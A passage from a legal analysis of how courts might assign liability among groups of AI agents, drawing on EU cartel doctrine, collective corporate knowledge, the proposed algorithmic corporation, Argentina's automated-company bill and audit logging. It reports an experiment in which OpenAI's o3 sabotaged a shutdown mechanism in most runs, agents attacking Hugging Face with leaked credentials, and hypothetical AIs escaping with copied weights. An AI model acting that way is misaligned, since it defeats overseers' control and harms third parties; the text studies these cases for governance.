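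Companies in the Akzo Nobel group joined a cartel in choline chloride, a vitamin that farmers add to animal feed. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's ban on cartels, fined five companies in the group, including the parent, which had taken no part in the cartel. The five were jointly and severally liable for the €20.99 million fine, so the Commission could collect the whole sum from any of them, but only once.

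The parent appealed and lost. The court held that when a parent owns all of a subsidiary's shares, the Commission may presume that it exercises decisive influence over the subsidiary's conduct. The parent can rebut the presumption by showing that the subsidiary acts independently on the market, and the court will consider all the economic, organizational and legal links between them. The Commission had argued that it was logical to put this burden on the parent because only the group has the information about how it operates. The Commission must still explain why it rejects a parent's evidence. A court faulted it for failing to do so in a case involving Air Liquide, according to the law firm Soulier Avocats.

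The American law firm Constantine Cannon, in *A Warning For Corporate Parents In The EU's Akzo Nobel Case*, calls this result directly contrary to a fundamental principle of US law. Akzo Nobel had made a related objection, that the rule amounts to strict liability, or liability without fault. The court replied that liability is personal because the economic unit itself committed the infringement. That reply depends on how the unit is defined, since it assumes that the parent was part of the wrongdoer, which the parent disputed.

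Choosing a larger unit also raises the maximum penalty, because a fine may not exceed 10% of the undertaking's yearly turnover. The appellants argued early on that the €20.99 million fine was more than 10% of Akzo Nobel Functional Chemicals' turnover. The argument failed because the limit was based on the whole group's turnover of €13 billion, so the maximum fine was €1.3 billion. The Commission fined the subsidiary even though it was created in June 1999, some months after the cartel had ended, because it had taken over most of its parent's choline chloride business.

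**Liability that runs downward.** The court extended the idea in 2021. A Spanish company, Sumal, had bought two trucks from a Spanish subsidiary of Daimler while Daimler was in a cartel with fourteen other truck makers. The Commission's decision named Daimler and not the subsidiary, but Sumal sued the subsidiary for €22,204.35. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment in Case C-882/19 Sumal* (2021), the victim of a cartel can do this by proving two things:

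- The parent and the subsidiary have close economic, organizational and legal links.
- The subsidiary's business has a specific link to the infringement, for example because it sells the products whose prices the cartel fixed.

Because the economic unit must be linked to the infringement, its boundary depends on which wrong was committed. *The Court of Justice's Sumal Judgment*, a scholarly commentary, explains that one parent can belong to several economic units at once, each with a different set of subsidiaries. If a group has a truck subsidiary and a bus subsidiary, the unit in a truck cartel is the parent and the truck company, while in a bus cartel it is the parent and the bus company. The planner in the three-agent example also belonged to two overlapping pairs, and the information measure gave no basis for choosing between them. A European court can choose because it knows which product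 the cartel involved.

The court can easily handle overlapping units because liability is joint and several, which means a victim can collect the full amount from any one member. The Owen value requires units that do not overlap because it divides the blame into shares. The victim does not need those shares, and the companies can dispute later how much each owes the others.

The commentary also shows how a rule that helps victims can burden the subsidiary. The truck seller may have known nothing about the cartel, but that is no defense. If the Commission has already found that the parent broke the law, the subsidiary can argue only that it was not part of the same unit. It cannot dispute the infringement, even if it had no chance to be heard during the Commission's investigation. Another commentary, *The Theory of Economic Unit and the 'Downward' Liability of Subsidiaries* (2022), objects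 to this liability, with "Better Not!" in its title. The objection seems strongest when the subsidiary has minority shareholders or creditors of its own, who would bear part of the cost of the parent's wrong.

The judgment also leaves unclear whether a subsidiary must sell the affected product to be liable, or whether benefiting from the cartel's profits is enough. According to the commentary, courts are likely to eventually hold sister companies liable for one another as well.

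### Knowledge that no single employee had

Even when the boundary of a company is settled, a court can face a smaller version of the same problem if an offense requires knowledge and no single employee had all of it. The standard American case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). According to case briefs by LexPlug and Quimbee, James McDonough visited a branch of the bank 31 times between May 1983 and July 1984. Each time, he cashed two to four checks together, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The law required the bank to report any cash transaction above $10,000, but it did not file the reports.

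One employee might know that McDonough was withdrawing more than $10,000, while a colleague in another office knew that such a withdrawal had to be reported. Neither would know that the bank was breaking the law. The court reasoned that large companies divide their duties into small parts, so a company's knowledge is the total of what its employees know through their work. The offense also had to be willful, which a jury could infer from the bank's flagrant indifference to its obligations.

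The main criticism is that combining what different employees knew does not make the company guilty. If no one person knew both facts, nobody decided to break the law, and it seems wrong to convict the company as if someone had. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to combine employees' knowledge in this way in a fraud case against the contractor Science Applications International Corporation, because the fraud statute required a more definite kind of knowledge. The lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein had argued in 1997 that courts cite *Bank of New England* for more than it decided, and that it is better understood as a case about deliberately ignoring the obvious.

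The critics have the better argument when an offense requires intent. The idea is easier to defend for negligence, since a company that splits a duty among several people can reasonably be expected to make sure they communicate. The strawberry case involves a similar split. The checking copy knew that the forecast looked ten times too high, and the ordering copy knew that an order was going out. If a court combined the knowledge of AI agents in the same way, it could find that the wholesaler had the warning when it ordered, without deciding whether the two copies were one agent.

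List's requirement of reasonable access to information is stricter than simply adding up what each person knew. Adding up knowledge counts a fact even if no channel connected the person who knew it to the person who acted.

Adding together what every agent knows would also have strange results for a large AI organization. OpenAI would count as knowing about the attack on Hugging Face as soon as the first agent planned it, although no agent had told a human. A company running a million agents would count as knowing almost everything any of them had read. The indifference standard looks much more usable, because a court would examine how OpenAI's staff responded to the warnings they had before the attack.

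### One taxi fleet, several responsible units

These rules identify different units even when the companies stay the same. Applied to Carlton's ten companies, they would give roughly the following answers.

| What happens | What a court would ask | Who answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cab injures a pedestrian | Which company owned the cab? | Seon alone |
| The same, with proof that the ten companies were really one business | Does a larger combine conduct the business? | All ten companies |
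| The same, with proof that Carlton mixed his own money with the companies' | Was he doing business for himself? | Carlton as well |
| The fleet's garage leaks hazardous solvent (US cleanup statute) | Who owned the garage, and who directed how it handled the waste? | The garage's owner and whoever gave the directions, possibly Carlton |
| A cab company fixes fares with a rival fleet (EU law) | Which companies formed an economic unit in that market? | Probably all ten, each for the whole sum |
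| A company fails to file a required report, and the relevant facts are spread among its clerks | What did the clerks know between them? | The company that employed them |

Whether the fleet counts as one company or ten depends on the purpose of the rule. Cartel rules are meant to stop businesses from fixing prices, and a corporate group sets its prices together, so they treat the group as one business. Limited liability is meant to let people invest without risking their homes, so it treats each registered company separately. A parent and its subsidiary can also be liable at the same time. CPC could have been liable for running the plant while its subsidiary was liable for owning it.

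Courts consider control almost everywhere, but they use it for different purposes. In *Akzo Nobel*, control was evidence that two companies formed one unit. In *Bestfoods* and *Vedanta*, control over the plant or the mine was the conduct for which the parent might be liable. In *Walkovszky*, control over the companies was not enough to make the owner liable. An AI developer that can stop any agent at any moment has a great deal of control, but whether that makes it responsible would depend on which of these rules a court applied.

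### Where the comparison with AI organizations breaks down

Much of this transfers to AI. A court could treat two instances as one agent under a rule about warnings and as two under a rule about access permissions, without contradicting itself. It could also adapt the presumption from the Akzo Nobel case and presume that instances under one account act as one agent unless the operator, who has the logs, proves otherwise. Controlling the account used to start, pay for and shut down the instances is probably the nearest equivalent of owning all the shares.

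Control is a less reliable test of unity among AI agents than among companies. Subsidiaries usually act alike because their parent company tells them to, but copies of a model can act alike without instructions because they have the same weights. Most agents in the Hugging Face attack seem to have joined without orders, so a court that looked for instructions would treat most of them as separate, while one that looked for shared tools and credentials would probably treat them as a unit.

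All the doctrines above start from registered persons and assign liability to them. A court can lift the corporate veil, for example, because it knows which company and which owners are on either side of it. Even the EU's economic unit can't pay a fine, and the court in the Akzo Nobel case said that the Commission must impute an infringement "unequivocally to a legal person on whom fines may be imposed". The court can define the unit loosely because it can always name a company within it. An AI organization also has companies that can be made to pay, but there is no comparable register of AI agents to help decide which one should lose its permissions.

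Company law also relies on knowing which humans act for a company. Arbel and colleagues point out that otherwise it would be impossible to tell whether someone with authority had caused the company to act, and that AIs cannot currently be identified in the same way. The Supreme Court could determine which company Williams was acting for by checking who employed him. But an AI instance, and each of its copies, could hold credentials from two companies at the same time. A court would then need a record of which credential the instance used for each act.

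**Units that appear and vanish.** The ten companies were still defendants when the Court of Appeals ruled, about four years after Walkovszky's injury. The attack on Hugging Face was over within days, and the agents' runs had ended. Under *Sumal*, a court asks which companies formed a unit when the infringement happened, which partly solves the problem of units that no longer exist. But the European definition also requires the unit to pursue an economic aim over the long term. A swarm that forms for an afternoon would probably fail that test, although the deployment that launched it might pass.

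Splitting an operation among agents is also much cheaper than splitting it among companies. Carlton had to register ten companies, and each needed licensed and insured cabs. An operator can start ten thousand copies of an agent with one instruction. Suppose a legislature required a fixed amount of insurance for each AI agent and limited a victim's claim to that amount. If each copy counted as an agent, the operator could give each one a tiny part of a dangerous task, and a victim could recover only one copy's insurance. If the whole deployment counted as one agent, the operator could buy a single policy for all ten thousand. The majority in *Walkovszky* let the legislature set the minimum insurance and then respected the split, an approach that works badly when splitting costs almost nothing.

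Keating's test would hold up better. He asked whether a business had enough capital for the harms it was certain to cause. Copying an agent does not change the answer if the amount of work stays the same, so a court could apply the test to an AI deployment without knowing how many agents it contains. The court would need to estimate the expected harm, which is hard for new systems, and to find a person or company to hold to the capital requirement. The owner is the obvious choice if there is one. If several companies own a set of AIs, or no one clearly does, someone would first have to create a legal person, as the proposal for algorithmic corporations (A-corps) would do.

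## The algorithmic corporation, a legal person for a shifting set of AIs

An algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, would be a company that humans own and AIs run. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Arbel and colleagues propose it as a way to govern AIs without first deciding how many of them there are. They argue that A-corps would give AIs thin identity by connecting each act to a human owner. More ambitiously, they argue that A-corps would also acquire thick identity, because A-corps without stable and coherent goals would run out of money.

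### Why human liability might not be enough

Thin identity takes more than record-keeping, because people who might be liable for an AI's conduct have a reason to hide their connection to it. Starting another instance is also far easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a shell company. In the household story, one log entry records an agent that called itself a particular version of Claude, but the name proves little because any agent can give any name.

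Arbel and colleagues argue that even perfect thin identity would leave much harm undeterred. The human behind an AI may be abroad, dead or bankrupt. More often, the human will be available but will have had no practical way to prevent the harm. They compare this to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. The law can hold Wal-Mart liable if a manager ordered the killing or hired the employee carelessly, but it would be perverse to hold only Wal-Mart liable, because the employee knows his own plans and can prevent the crime by not committing it.

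An AI agent's goals come from its training, the operator's instructions, the user's request and whatever it encounters as it works, so nobody who contributed to them knows exactly what they are. Checking every decision the agent makes would remove most of the reason for using one.

The argument requires only that AIs pursue goals and adjust when something makes a goal harder to reach, not that they are conscious. If a fine would use up money a competent agent needs, the agent should avoid the conduct that leads to the fine. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which readers can change legal payoffs and watch language models respond, though their article gives no results from it.

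The employee comparison has a weak point. A murderer who goes to prison loses years of his life, whatever he hoped to achieve, but an AI whose run ends with its task may have nothing left to lose, like the attackers in the Hugging Face case. Sanctions on AIs therefore need to threaten something that outlasts a single run and that the AI has a reason to protect.

### The twins and the six obstacles

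Sanctions also have to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's crimes and give her own money to Betty before a court can take it. The law has to treat these twins as one agent and punish both.

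The correct count therefore depends on what the twins want. This is close to Jørgensen and colleagues' test of whether treating a group as a single goal-seeker would predict its behavior. It is unclear which pair of twins AI copies resemble. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether models would allow a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the prompt mentioned shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself", and models that already resisted did so more when told that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend their self-concern to copies. That is possible, but the models may have just responded to a more alarming prompt, and o3 is now an old model.

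They list six obstacles to counting AIs by their goals:

- Swarms: an agent can start seventeen copies of itself, and it is hard to say where one bundle of goals and beliefs stops and the next begins.
- Cooperation across models: agents from different companies can work together so closely that the underlying model is a poor guide to who belongs with whom.
- Gradual replacement: an agent may receive new weights, instructions and context until nothing of the original remains, like the ship of Theseus.
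- Rapid creation and destruction: one instance lasts for seconds and another for years, so no single rule about persistence fits both.
- Copying: an operator can copy the weights alone, the weights with their instructions, or the whole conversation, and two copies may inherit different parts of the original.
- Limits on observation: nobody can yet read an AI's goals from its weights, and two instances may behave alike for different reasons.

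The last obstacle is mostly a lack of knowledge, which better tools for examining models could reduce. The other obstacles can leave the number of agents undetermined even with perfect records. For example, nothing in a model's weights would settle how much an agent can change before it becomes a different agent. Arbel and colleagues do not distinguish between not knowing the number and the number being undetermined, and they intend their scheme to avoid both problems.

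### How an A-corp would work

The mechanism combines company registration with the kind of digital credentials that already protect websites and bank transfers.

1. Humans set up the A-corp and disclose that they own it. A change of owner takes effect only once it is on the public record. The A-corp gets a unique number, much like a passport number.
2. The A-corp also gets a private key, a secret code that produces digital signatures. A public register stores a matching public key, with which anyone can check a signature. In a later summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib have the government issue the private key.
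3. The owners give the private key to a managing AI, which can then spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.
4. The manager issues tokens, which are limited credentials, to other AIs. A token might allow purchases up to $100 or expire after a day, and the manager can revoke it.
5. Anyone who deals with one of these AIs checks its token against the register. If the register also lists what each token allows, a transaction outside those limits fails, like a credit card payment above the cardholder's limit.
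6. Whatever an AI does under the A-corp's credentials counts as the A-corp's own act.

The last step matters most for responsibility. An ordinary company can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside the scope of their job. An A-corp could not use this defense, because the law would not recognize any agent inside it. A court would not need to know whether two token holders are the same AI, or whether either still exists.

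The owners would have limited liability by default. Arbel and colleagues argue that making owners pay for harms they could not have prevented does little to prevent such harms, and that limited liability would encourage people to register their AIs. They are not dogmatic about this and say the law could make owners fully liable if experience showed a need.

Wyoming and Tennessee have laid some of the legal groundwork for algorithmic corporations (A-corps) by recognizing decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which can make decisions through software instead of human managers. DAOs typically use blockchains and often keep their members anonymous, while an A-corp would not need a blockchain and would disclose its owners.

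### The strawberry order as an A-corp's act

Suppose the grocery wholesaler had put its purchasing agent in an A-corp and given it $60,000. The forecasting company runs an A-corp of its own. The orchestrator holds the private key of the wholesaler's A-corp and hands out these tokens:

| Holder | What the token allows |
| --- | --- |
| Quote-collecting copy | Ask suppliers for prices |
| Checking copy | Read past sales |
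| Ordering copy | Buy fruit |
| Forecaster | Read past sales |

The ordering copy signs an order for 9,000 crates. The farm cooperative's software checks the signature, finds that the token covers fruit, and accepts the order. When the wholesaler cancels, the cooperative sues the wholesaler's A-corp for $150,000. The A-corp cannot defend itself by arguing that the ordering copy never received the checking copy's warning, because the order was the A-corp's own act.

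The forecaster belongs to a different A-corp, so the register also shows that it was not part of the team. If a court divided the loss equally between the two A-corps, as the Shapley value would with two players, each would owe $75,000. The cooperative could collect $60,000 from one and $75,000 from the other. To get the last $15,000, it would have to persuade a court to pierce the veil or show that the wholesaler itself had been careless.

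An A-corp could also have prevented the loss. If the $150,000 was the full price, the 900 crates the wholesaler needed would have cost $15,000. A public limit of $25,000 on the ordering copy's token would have blocked the larger order. But a wholesaler could set such a limit today without creating a new kind of company.

The scheme is much less clear about what the A-corp knows, because nobody signs for receiving a warning as they would for a transaction. If the cooperative had to prove that the A-corp knew the order was a mistake, the court would still have to decide whether to combine what the orchestrator and the ordering copy knew.

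### Whether competition would make each A-corp one agent

So far, the strawberry example involves only thin identity and a rule about who pays. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to follow from what they call the resource constraint thesis. An AI needs computing power to run and money to do almost anything else. If an A-corp holds these resources, the managing AI has a reason to guard them and to share control only with AIs that have the same goals.

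The paper gives the example of two copies of Claude in an algorithmic corporation (A-corp). One holds the key and has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul. The other wants to book a flight to Copenhagen and asks for access. The first copy can't tell whether they are rivals, so it might let the second research taxis to the airport, then let it book one, and extend its permissions as trust grows. The second may accept because it can do nothing without an A-corp. Low-level AIs with different goals could also work for the A-corp if it let them use a small part of its resources for their own purposes.

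Sometimes the manager will trust the wrong AI. The two will then race to spend the money on different goals until it runs out and the A-corp fails. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to be coherent agents that respond to fines and lawsuits as firms do. The state would not need to know which AIs share goals because A-corps would organize themselves around shared goals.

For this to work, at least four things would have to be true.

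- The manager has to value the A-corp's assets beyond its current task. An AI that only has to book one flight loses nothing if the A-corp goes bankrupt the next day.
- The manager has to have some lasting control of the assets. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that a human owner whose goals differ from the AI's could take all the money as dividends and close the A-corp. They suggest that owners of profitable A-corps might prefer to pay the AIs a kind of salary. If owners don't, a fine mostly hurts the owner, and the law is back to governing a human.
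- The manager has to judge other AIs' goals reasonably well. Arbel and colleagues accept that even an AI that understood its own goals would not gain special insight into a different company's model.
- Bankruptcy has to come quickly and to the right A-corps. An owner may keep a confused A-corp alive with fresh money, while a coherent one may fail because the price of strawberries fell.

The fourth condition is the most doubtful. Competition rewards A-corps for staying solvent, which doesn't require having coherent goals or obeying the law. An A-corp that made money from an untraced fraud would do very well. The blog summary says that the surviving A-corps will "by definition" be the ones that managed to cohere, but this is a prediction that could be false. Ordinary companies survive for decades with departments that work against each other.

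Arbel and colleagues report no test of the claim that competition among groups of AIs produces coherent groups. Existing experiments address only parts of it, such as whether models respond to incentives. Researchers could test the claim in a simulated market by giving many groups of agents a budget and a key, putting members with conflicting goals in some of them, fining the groups for harmful acts, and replacing those that go bankrupt. They could then apply the causal test by Jørgensen and colleagues to see whether the survivors behave more like single goal-seekers than the original groups did. Even after a positive result, researchers would still know little about how long the process takes in a real economy, where the A-corps that fail may cause a lot of harm first.

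A related worry is that an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. Arbel and colleagues answer that the A-corp would have to gather its resources where courts could see and seize them, and that other A-corps with an interest in orderly trade might help to resist it. These checks could work as long as the courts and the other A-corps remain stronger than the one that misbehaves, which the resource thesis does not guarantee.

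### Five hard cases for the register

**Nested A-corps.** A manager may give tokens to another A-corp, so groupings can again be nested. Suppose the wholesaler's A-corp gives the forecaster's A-corp a token to place orders directly. An order the forecaster signs with that token is the wholesaler's act under the scheme, but the forecaster's A-corp also did something, and Arbel and colleagues do not say whether one act can belong to both. This is probably the easiest of the five cases, because existing law often holds both an agent and the person it works for liable, and each A-corp would have a number, an owner and some assets. Courts already face similar questions in corporate groups.

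**One AI in two A-corps.** An AI that serves two A-corps is harder to deal with. The signature on a contract shows which A-corp the AI was acting for, but not whether something it learned while working for the first counts as known to the second. An AI with access to both sets of assets could also take risks through one A-corp and keep the gains in the other. Laws against fraudulent transfers would catch some of this. Arbel and colleagues offer no rule for an AI with two employers, but a court might borrow the "change hats" presumption from *Bestfoods*.

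**One AI, many A-corps.** Proponents of the A-corp expect registration and capital requirements to make each new one costly, and they point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers. But AT&T would gain little by doing so, whereas William Carlton gained a great deal from splitting up his taxi fleet. An AI whose copies do not mind which of them succeeds would have the same reason as Carlton to put each risky job in a separate A-corp with almost no assets. By the logic of the twins, a court should then treat all the A-corps as one agent, but the register would list them separately.

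Disclosure of ownership would help with this. If the same human owned a hundred A-corps, the register would show it, and a court could presume that they formed one unit, much as European courts do with wholly owned subsidiaries. Arbel and colleagues also want courts to have little tolerance for such maneuvers. They are less helpful on AIs that abandon an A-corp when it gets into trouble and continue under another. They promise to address criminals who switch identities, but do not do so in their section on objections.

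The largest gap in the A-corp proposal is acts that no A-corp signed. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would fail, partly because criminals prefer anonymity and a pedestrian cannot check the credentials of the car that hits him. They propose requiring AIs that take significant public actions to register, and requiring businesses to check that registration. A business that did not check could face penalties such as shared liability. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare. An AI that copied its own weights and escaped would have no A-corp, and they expect it would struggle to buy computing power because sellers would prefer customers they can sue.

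This does not cover an AI that has an A-corp but acts without signing. The rule that an A-corp does nothing in law without its certificate makes sense for contracts, but an agent doesn't need a certificate to break into a network. In the household story, signatures might show who bought an optimization service, but the intrusion itself would be unsigned, so the defense contractor would again have to find out which AI did it. An escaped AI could also steal what it needed instead of buying it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials that someone had left exposed online.

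A legislature could fill part of the gap by attributing every unsigned act to the A-corp whose account paid for the computing power. This rule would identify OpenAI's account in the Hugging Face case if the cloud company kept records.

An A-corp with few assets has little to lose from causing harm. Suppose one holds $10,000 and can take a shortcut that would earn $5,000 but has a 10% chance of causing $1 million in harm. The expected harm is $100,000, but the A-corp can lose at most the $15,000 it would then hold. Its expected loss is therefore $1,500, so the shortcut is profitable. Arbel and colleagues reply that business partners may refuse to deal with poorly funded A-corps and that courts can pierce the corporate veil. But strangers harmed by an A-corp never chose to deal with it, and *Walkovszky* shows that a court may decline to pierce the veil when the only ground is that a company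 has few assets. A capital requirement like the one in Judge Keating's dissent would address the problem more directly.

### The case for leaving responsibility with humans and firms

Many legal scholars think the law can manage without treating AIs as agents. According to Arbel and colleagues, Jack Balkin argues that the law does not regard AI agents as having rights or responsibilities, so the important question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Maarten Herbosch wrote in 2025 that AI agents were still too limited and too dependent on human consultation to make "e-persons" attractive. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl (not the Riedl who ran the number-guessing experiment) argue that existing technical and commercial systems already restrain much bad behavior by agents, and that humans and the firms deploying the agents should stay responsible.

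Arbel and colleagues call Herbosch's observation dated, since the length of tasks AIs can complete has been growing quickly. They are right about the growth. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over several days without consulting a human. But this growth in capability does not show that the law needs to sanction agents directly, since California could sue OpenAI without treating any of its agents as a legal person.

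The disagreement is largely about harms that no human could reasonably have prevented. Arbel and colleagues think that holding the human liable for these achieves little, but this seems to underestimate the effect on owners. An owner who must pay for every harm, careful or not, has a reason to deploy fewer agents, choose safer ones or buy insurance, even if no particular accident was predictable. Sanctions on the AI might add something where an owner has no money or has disappeared. But the A-corp would then need assets of its own, and the owner who is supposed to provide them may be the one who has no money.

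The A-corp would leave some human responsibility in place, because a human who orders wrongdoing or negligently creates a dangerous AI would stay liable. California's claims against OpenAI concern the company's own conduct, so an A-corp would probably not have blocked them. The A-corp conflicts with human responsibility mainly over limited liability, which could leave victims with less than they would get from the owner today. A version that kept the register and the keys but made owners fully liable would preserve most of the thin identity. Owners would have less reason to register, though, so mandatory registration would matter more.

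Lynn LoPucki raised a different objection in 2018, arguing that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would be mostly useful for crime. He also worried that they would move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues respond that large countries could make registration a condition of access to things these businesses would struggle to do without, such as American markets or computing power. This approach depends on those countries acting before a permissive one attracts the businesses.

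O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, takes a middle position. He would make AI agents "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily any rights. The alternative of asking whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law is awkward when an AI does things no human can, such as copying itself or talking to hundreds of people at once. Actual duties would also support the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs, because that rule applies only if the employee committed a wrong. However, the proposal requires a way to count actors. O'Keefe says that courts may have to develop doctrines for deciding when several instances of a model are the same actor, but he does not supply one.

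Another alternative is to label the AIs without making them legal persons. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed attaching IDs to AI systems, for example to a single chat session, so that people dealing with a system could find information about it. Arbel and colleagues say this could solve the thin problem but not the thick one. In the strawberry case, IDs would distinguish all five instances and could be used to trace each to the company running it, but they would not show which instances belong together. The A-corp groups the instances but makes the individual ones legally invisible. IDs and A-corps would work better together, because investigators tracing tokens would want to know which instance held each token.

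### Argentina's bill for automated companies

Argentina may be the first country to put a version of the algorithmic corporation into its general company law. President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill for a new General Companies Law on May 29, 2026. The Corrientes provincial senate's *Resolución Nº 14* identifies the bill as file PE-193/26 and, out of concern for provincial powers, asks the province's national senators to act on it. Existing Argentine law does not provide for a company without people behind it, according to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*.

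Article 14 of the bill, as quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, defines an automated company as one that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. The company would be liable with its own assets for harm that its AI agents cause, and the AI itself would not become a legal person. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites researchers at the University of Buenos Aires who found that the original text would also have allowed AI agents to sit on the board.

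This settles part of the counting problem as an A-corp does, because the company is responsible however many agents it runs. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) identified the most delicate legal question as how to attribute intent and responsibility, and how to prove anything, once a business has no human operators. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib object on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the company must include "Automatizada" in its name, but the bill has no register of keys and does not require the company to disclose its real owners. A victim who knows only that some AI agent caused the harm, and not which company ran it, may never find out whom to sue.

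They make the same point in response to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warned that legal personhood would give AI a master key to our financial, economic and political systems. They reply that AIs are entering those systems anyway, and that registration would make them visible to the legal system. This reply is persuasive for AIs whose operators register them, but Harari's worry also covers AIs that follow the rules while gaining great influence.

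The bill met resistance in the Senate. The governing bloc revived it in August after it had stalled, as Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado*. Ricardo Nissen, the former head of the companies regulator, said at a committee hearing that the reform would turn companies into a trap that let dishonest owners escape unharmed, according to La Nueva's *Senado*. He objected to the whole law, and his objection resembles the old complaint about Carlton's taxis more than a complaint about AI.

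That month, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced that the bloc wanted to require human responsible persons in automated companies, iProfesional reports. A separate Cámara de Diputados bill, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also allow automated companies but includes provisions on identifying the real owners and on human responsibility. Both changes would bring Argentina closer to thin identity. The government's bill was still before the Senate in early October, so the final text could differ a good deal from the government's version of Article 14.

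## What an audit can record when the responsible unit is unsettled

A register of A-corps would let an investigator trace a signed order to a company. Most AI organizations have no such register, so after a failure an investigator mainly has the logs that the operators kept. Those logs limit what anyone can work out later, including which instances could count as one agent.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) covers this problem in a report by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization. The Australian government commissioned and paid for the report but is not committed to its advice. The report sorts deployments by who governs the agents. One organization may run all of them, several organizations may share a set of rules, or the agents may interact with unknown parties on the open internet.

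### Failures without a decisive step

Reid and colleagues use "attribution" for the work of finding which agents and principals caused an outcome. A principal is the person or organization for whom an agent acts. Finding the agent can go wrong in three ways:

- Traceability: the record of what happened is incomplete or scattered.
- Classification: the record is complete, but it is hard to tell which step was decisive.
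- Diffuse causation: there is no decisive step, because the harm came from the interaction of many individually reasonable actions.

Suppose three agents plan a delivery driver's day. One adds a stop, one shortens a loading slot, and one moves up the depot's closing time. Each change is sensible on its own, but together they leave no time for the driver's legally required rest break.

Reid and colleagues think that better record-keeping can deal with traceability and classification, but that diffuse causation can be attributed only to the participating agents together. This seems too optimistic about classification, since the experts in the study by In and colleagues often blamed different steps even when they had complete traces. It is also unclear what counts as a participating agent. If the three schedulers are separate agents, no single one of them produced the illegal schedule, but if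 they are one agent, that agent did.

An investigator may also find the agent but not the person behind it. This happens when several people's agents share one account, when an agent serves several people without logging which of them it is working for, or when nobody has linked the agent's ID to an owner. Reid and colleagues say mature identity standards can already close these gaps.

They recommend four main controls within a single organization:

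- Log the whole chain of actions, messages, intermediate outputs and changes of state.
- Give every instance its own lasting ID, instead of one ID per model or type of agent.
- Link each ID to a named person who answers for it.
- Decide in advance which role or owner will answer for failures, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding one decisive actor.

When several organizations are involved, they should share an identity system and a tamper-evident log, and each should sign the records of its own agents.

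### What the record needs to contain

Logging by instance works well when the boundary between agents is unsettled, even if the instance is often the wrong unit for blame, because an auditor can combine the entries of several instances but cannot separate entries that the operator merged.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI agents, would record six things for every action: who requested it, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out, which tool that agent used, under whose authority, and under which constraints. An orchestrator would have to keep each worker's full entry instead of a summary. An entry such as "the agent decided to pay" doesn't show whether the worker chose to pay or was following orders. It also treats the orchestrator and the worker as one agent, even if nobody meant to group them that way.

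To test several groupings later, an auditor would need more detail on some points:

- Delegation and acceptance: in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the agent that delegates a task has to monitor it from the moment it asks, but the recipient has no duty to deliver until it agrees. A log of requests alone cannot show who had that duty.
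- Permissions at the time of each action: Reid and colleagues describe a company that lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. If the log contained only the original limit, the deal would look authorized.
- What each agent received, and what it took that to mean: in another of their examples, a booking agent assumes that a contractor is an executive and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. The request itself was accurate, so the error would appear only in a log of what the agent inferred.
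- Shared resources, such as folders, memory, credentials and model weights: these are often the best evidence that two instances belong together, and they are missing from *SARC*'s six questions.
- The people behind each agent: there may be several. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes delegations that are valid only if a set number of people approve them, such as two managers out of three.

An audit can record much of this with little delay. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each tool call before it runs and signs a record of it. The system added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. But it recorded only the agent that made the call and its session, not the full chain of delegation behind the call.

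### One record under two groupings

In this invented record, an insurer uses three agents, a planner, a drafter and a checker, to settle a claim for a flooded kitchen. The planner and checker run on the same model with the same standing instructions, and Ruiz, a claims manager, answers for both. The drafter works in the same folder as the planner but belongs to a drafting firm, where Chen answers for it.

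| Entry | From and to | Message | Permission | Who answers for the sender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ruiz to planner | Settle the claim. A new rule caps water damage at $10,000. | Make offers up to $50,000 | Ruiz |
| 2 | Planner to drafter | Draft an offer from the claim file. | Read and write in the shared folder | Ruiz |
| 3 | Drafter to planner | Here is a draft offer of $40,000. | None | Chen |
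| 4 | Planner to checker | Check that the sums in this draft add up. | Read the draft | Ruiz |
| 5 | Checker to planner | The sums add up. | None | Ruiz |
| 6 | Planner to customer | We offer you $40,000. | Uses the permission in entry 1 | Ruiz |

The customer accepts, and the insurer loses $30,000. A test based on shared memory would group the planner with the drafter, while a test based on the model and its instructions would group the planner with the checker.

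| Question | Planner and drafter are one agent | Planner and checker are one agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
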